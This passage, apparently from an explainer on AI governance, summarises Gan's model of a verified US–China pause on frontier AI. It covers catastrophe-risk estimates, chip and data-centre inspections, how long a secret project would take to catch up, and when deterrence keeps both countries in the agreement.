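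In December China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor ruled out a pause, and Trump rejected one. The Qiushi essay weakens the claim that Beijing doesn't see the danger, but it doesn't set policy, and a government that worries about AI could easily still refuse to admit American inspectors.

### Would China join?

The best reason to expect China to join is that a joint pause could make both countries safer than either could make itself. In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, a 12-month joint pause with safety research leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer than 12 months without the follower overtaking the leader. The risk falls to 7% if both countries stop for 24 months, and to 2.3% if they stop for 36.

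Those low figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If both countries instead go on to finish after the pause, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk, compared with 99% for a race.

Gan also notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, as would be true of the two leading AI powers. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons while remaining enemies. China may also hold back for its own reasons, as Amodei expects.

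The main reason to doubt a joint slowdown is that it would keep China in second place. If the Chinese government thinks it could catch up, it would give up more than Washington by pausing, and it may suspect that the pause is meant to keep it behind. Amodei's plan adds to that suspicion because he wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it negotiates. The Toda Peace Institute objects on similar grounds to starting with a coalition of democracies. It argues that if rich countries design a system and then present it to the rest of the world, other countries are unlikely to cooperate as much as effective governance requires.

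Inspections are another difficulty. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Inspectors who can tell what a data centre is training might also learn how to train the same model, or where to attack the data centre. China or the United States might therefore want a pause but refuse the inspections that would make it credible.

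### What inspectors would check

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, shows what a verified pause might involve. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would check three things during the pause:

- **Chips.** Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count the chips. They could compare the count with what the few advanced chip factories had produced.
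- **Data centres.** Inspectors would audit the buildings where the chips run. Large ones need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide.
- **Training runs.** Training would take place only in audited data centres, and each country would make its research transparent, so that inspectors could tell forbidden capability research from safety work and customer service.

Chips are the easiest to count, but the scale of smuggling to China shows how many can be missed. Training runs are harder to count, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Even within the United States, Larsen and Dean expected auditors using extra checks to be wrong by about 6%.

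If inspectors miss a small share of a country's compute, a secret project could move faster than that share suggests. In Gan's model, a country at full speed uses half its compute for capability research. By the square-root rule, a secret project with only 1% of the country's compute would start at about 14% of that speed (√(0.01 ÷ 0.5)). Since total compute doubles every six months, the same 1% would be 16 times as much compute two years later. The project could then work at 57% of the original full speed for the same level of capability, even though inspectors were still missing only 1% of the country's compute.

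### Why an agreement weakens with time

Gan shows that this growth puts a time limit on a pause. If both countries stopped capability research but continued safety research, with the follower six months behind, the follower would at first need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart. That period would shrink to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

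To find out when both countries would keep the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The values come from simple assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side advances unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

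Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Inspections can change this, and Gan works out how much of them an agreement needs:

1. **Deterrence.** If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, which is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0).
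2. **Intensity.** If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m per month, their chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, so a shorter window calls for more intensive inspections.
3. **Consent.** Inspections cost each country 27m, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

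The agreement can last only while both countries will pay for enough inspections to deter cheating. That requires the follower's catch-up time to be at least 6.9 months, and it falls to that level at month 18.9. After that, enough inspections to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Conditions, for a planned 36-month pause | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
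|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer, cutting the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third in Gan's simulation. Applied to the 10% in the example, that reduction raises the value of cooperating to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and inspections are worth more. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement needs a longer window than the 12 months available on the first day, so it never begins. If they cost half as much, the agreement doesn't collapse at month 31.8. By then the scheduled restart is so close that a cheat could not catch up before it, and Gan's calculation no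 longer applies.

The two countries could also fail to start cooperating. Even if each would keep the agreement if it trusted the other to do the same, each would still race if it expected the other to race.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the values and inspection costs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. With the risks from his own simulation, where a race carries an 80% risk, the leader would at first keep waiting even if the follower cheated, because joining the race would be so dangerous. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, cooperation is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

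Deterrence is also a weak standard, because with a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway goes undetected 68% of the time. A government that wanted to hold the chance of undetected cheating to 10% at the start would need inspections about three and a half times as intensive as either country would pay for in the example. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and he counts the money inspections cost but not the secrets they might expose.

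Other assumptions make the agreement look weaker than it might be. Gan treats a country as beaten once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, though, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that milestone first were all that mattered, the follower would gain little by working in secret. The countries could also renew the agreement in stages, which would give each more reason to keep the other's trust.

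Whether an agreement is possible also depends on the follower's strength. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the basic cost of inspections. Chip controls that kept the follower weak would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, even if they made China less willing to sign it.

Plan A would be harder to carry out than Gan's example, because its pause would last five years. It would also start when AI is more advanced, so his dates don't apply directly. Both countries would probably need inexpensive inspections, matched safety research and a way to restart quickly. They could also stop adding chips. In the model, the time needed to catch up shrinks only because compute grows, so a joint limit on new chips would remove the deadline, provided inspectors could also monitor the chip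 factories.
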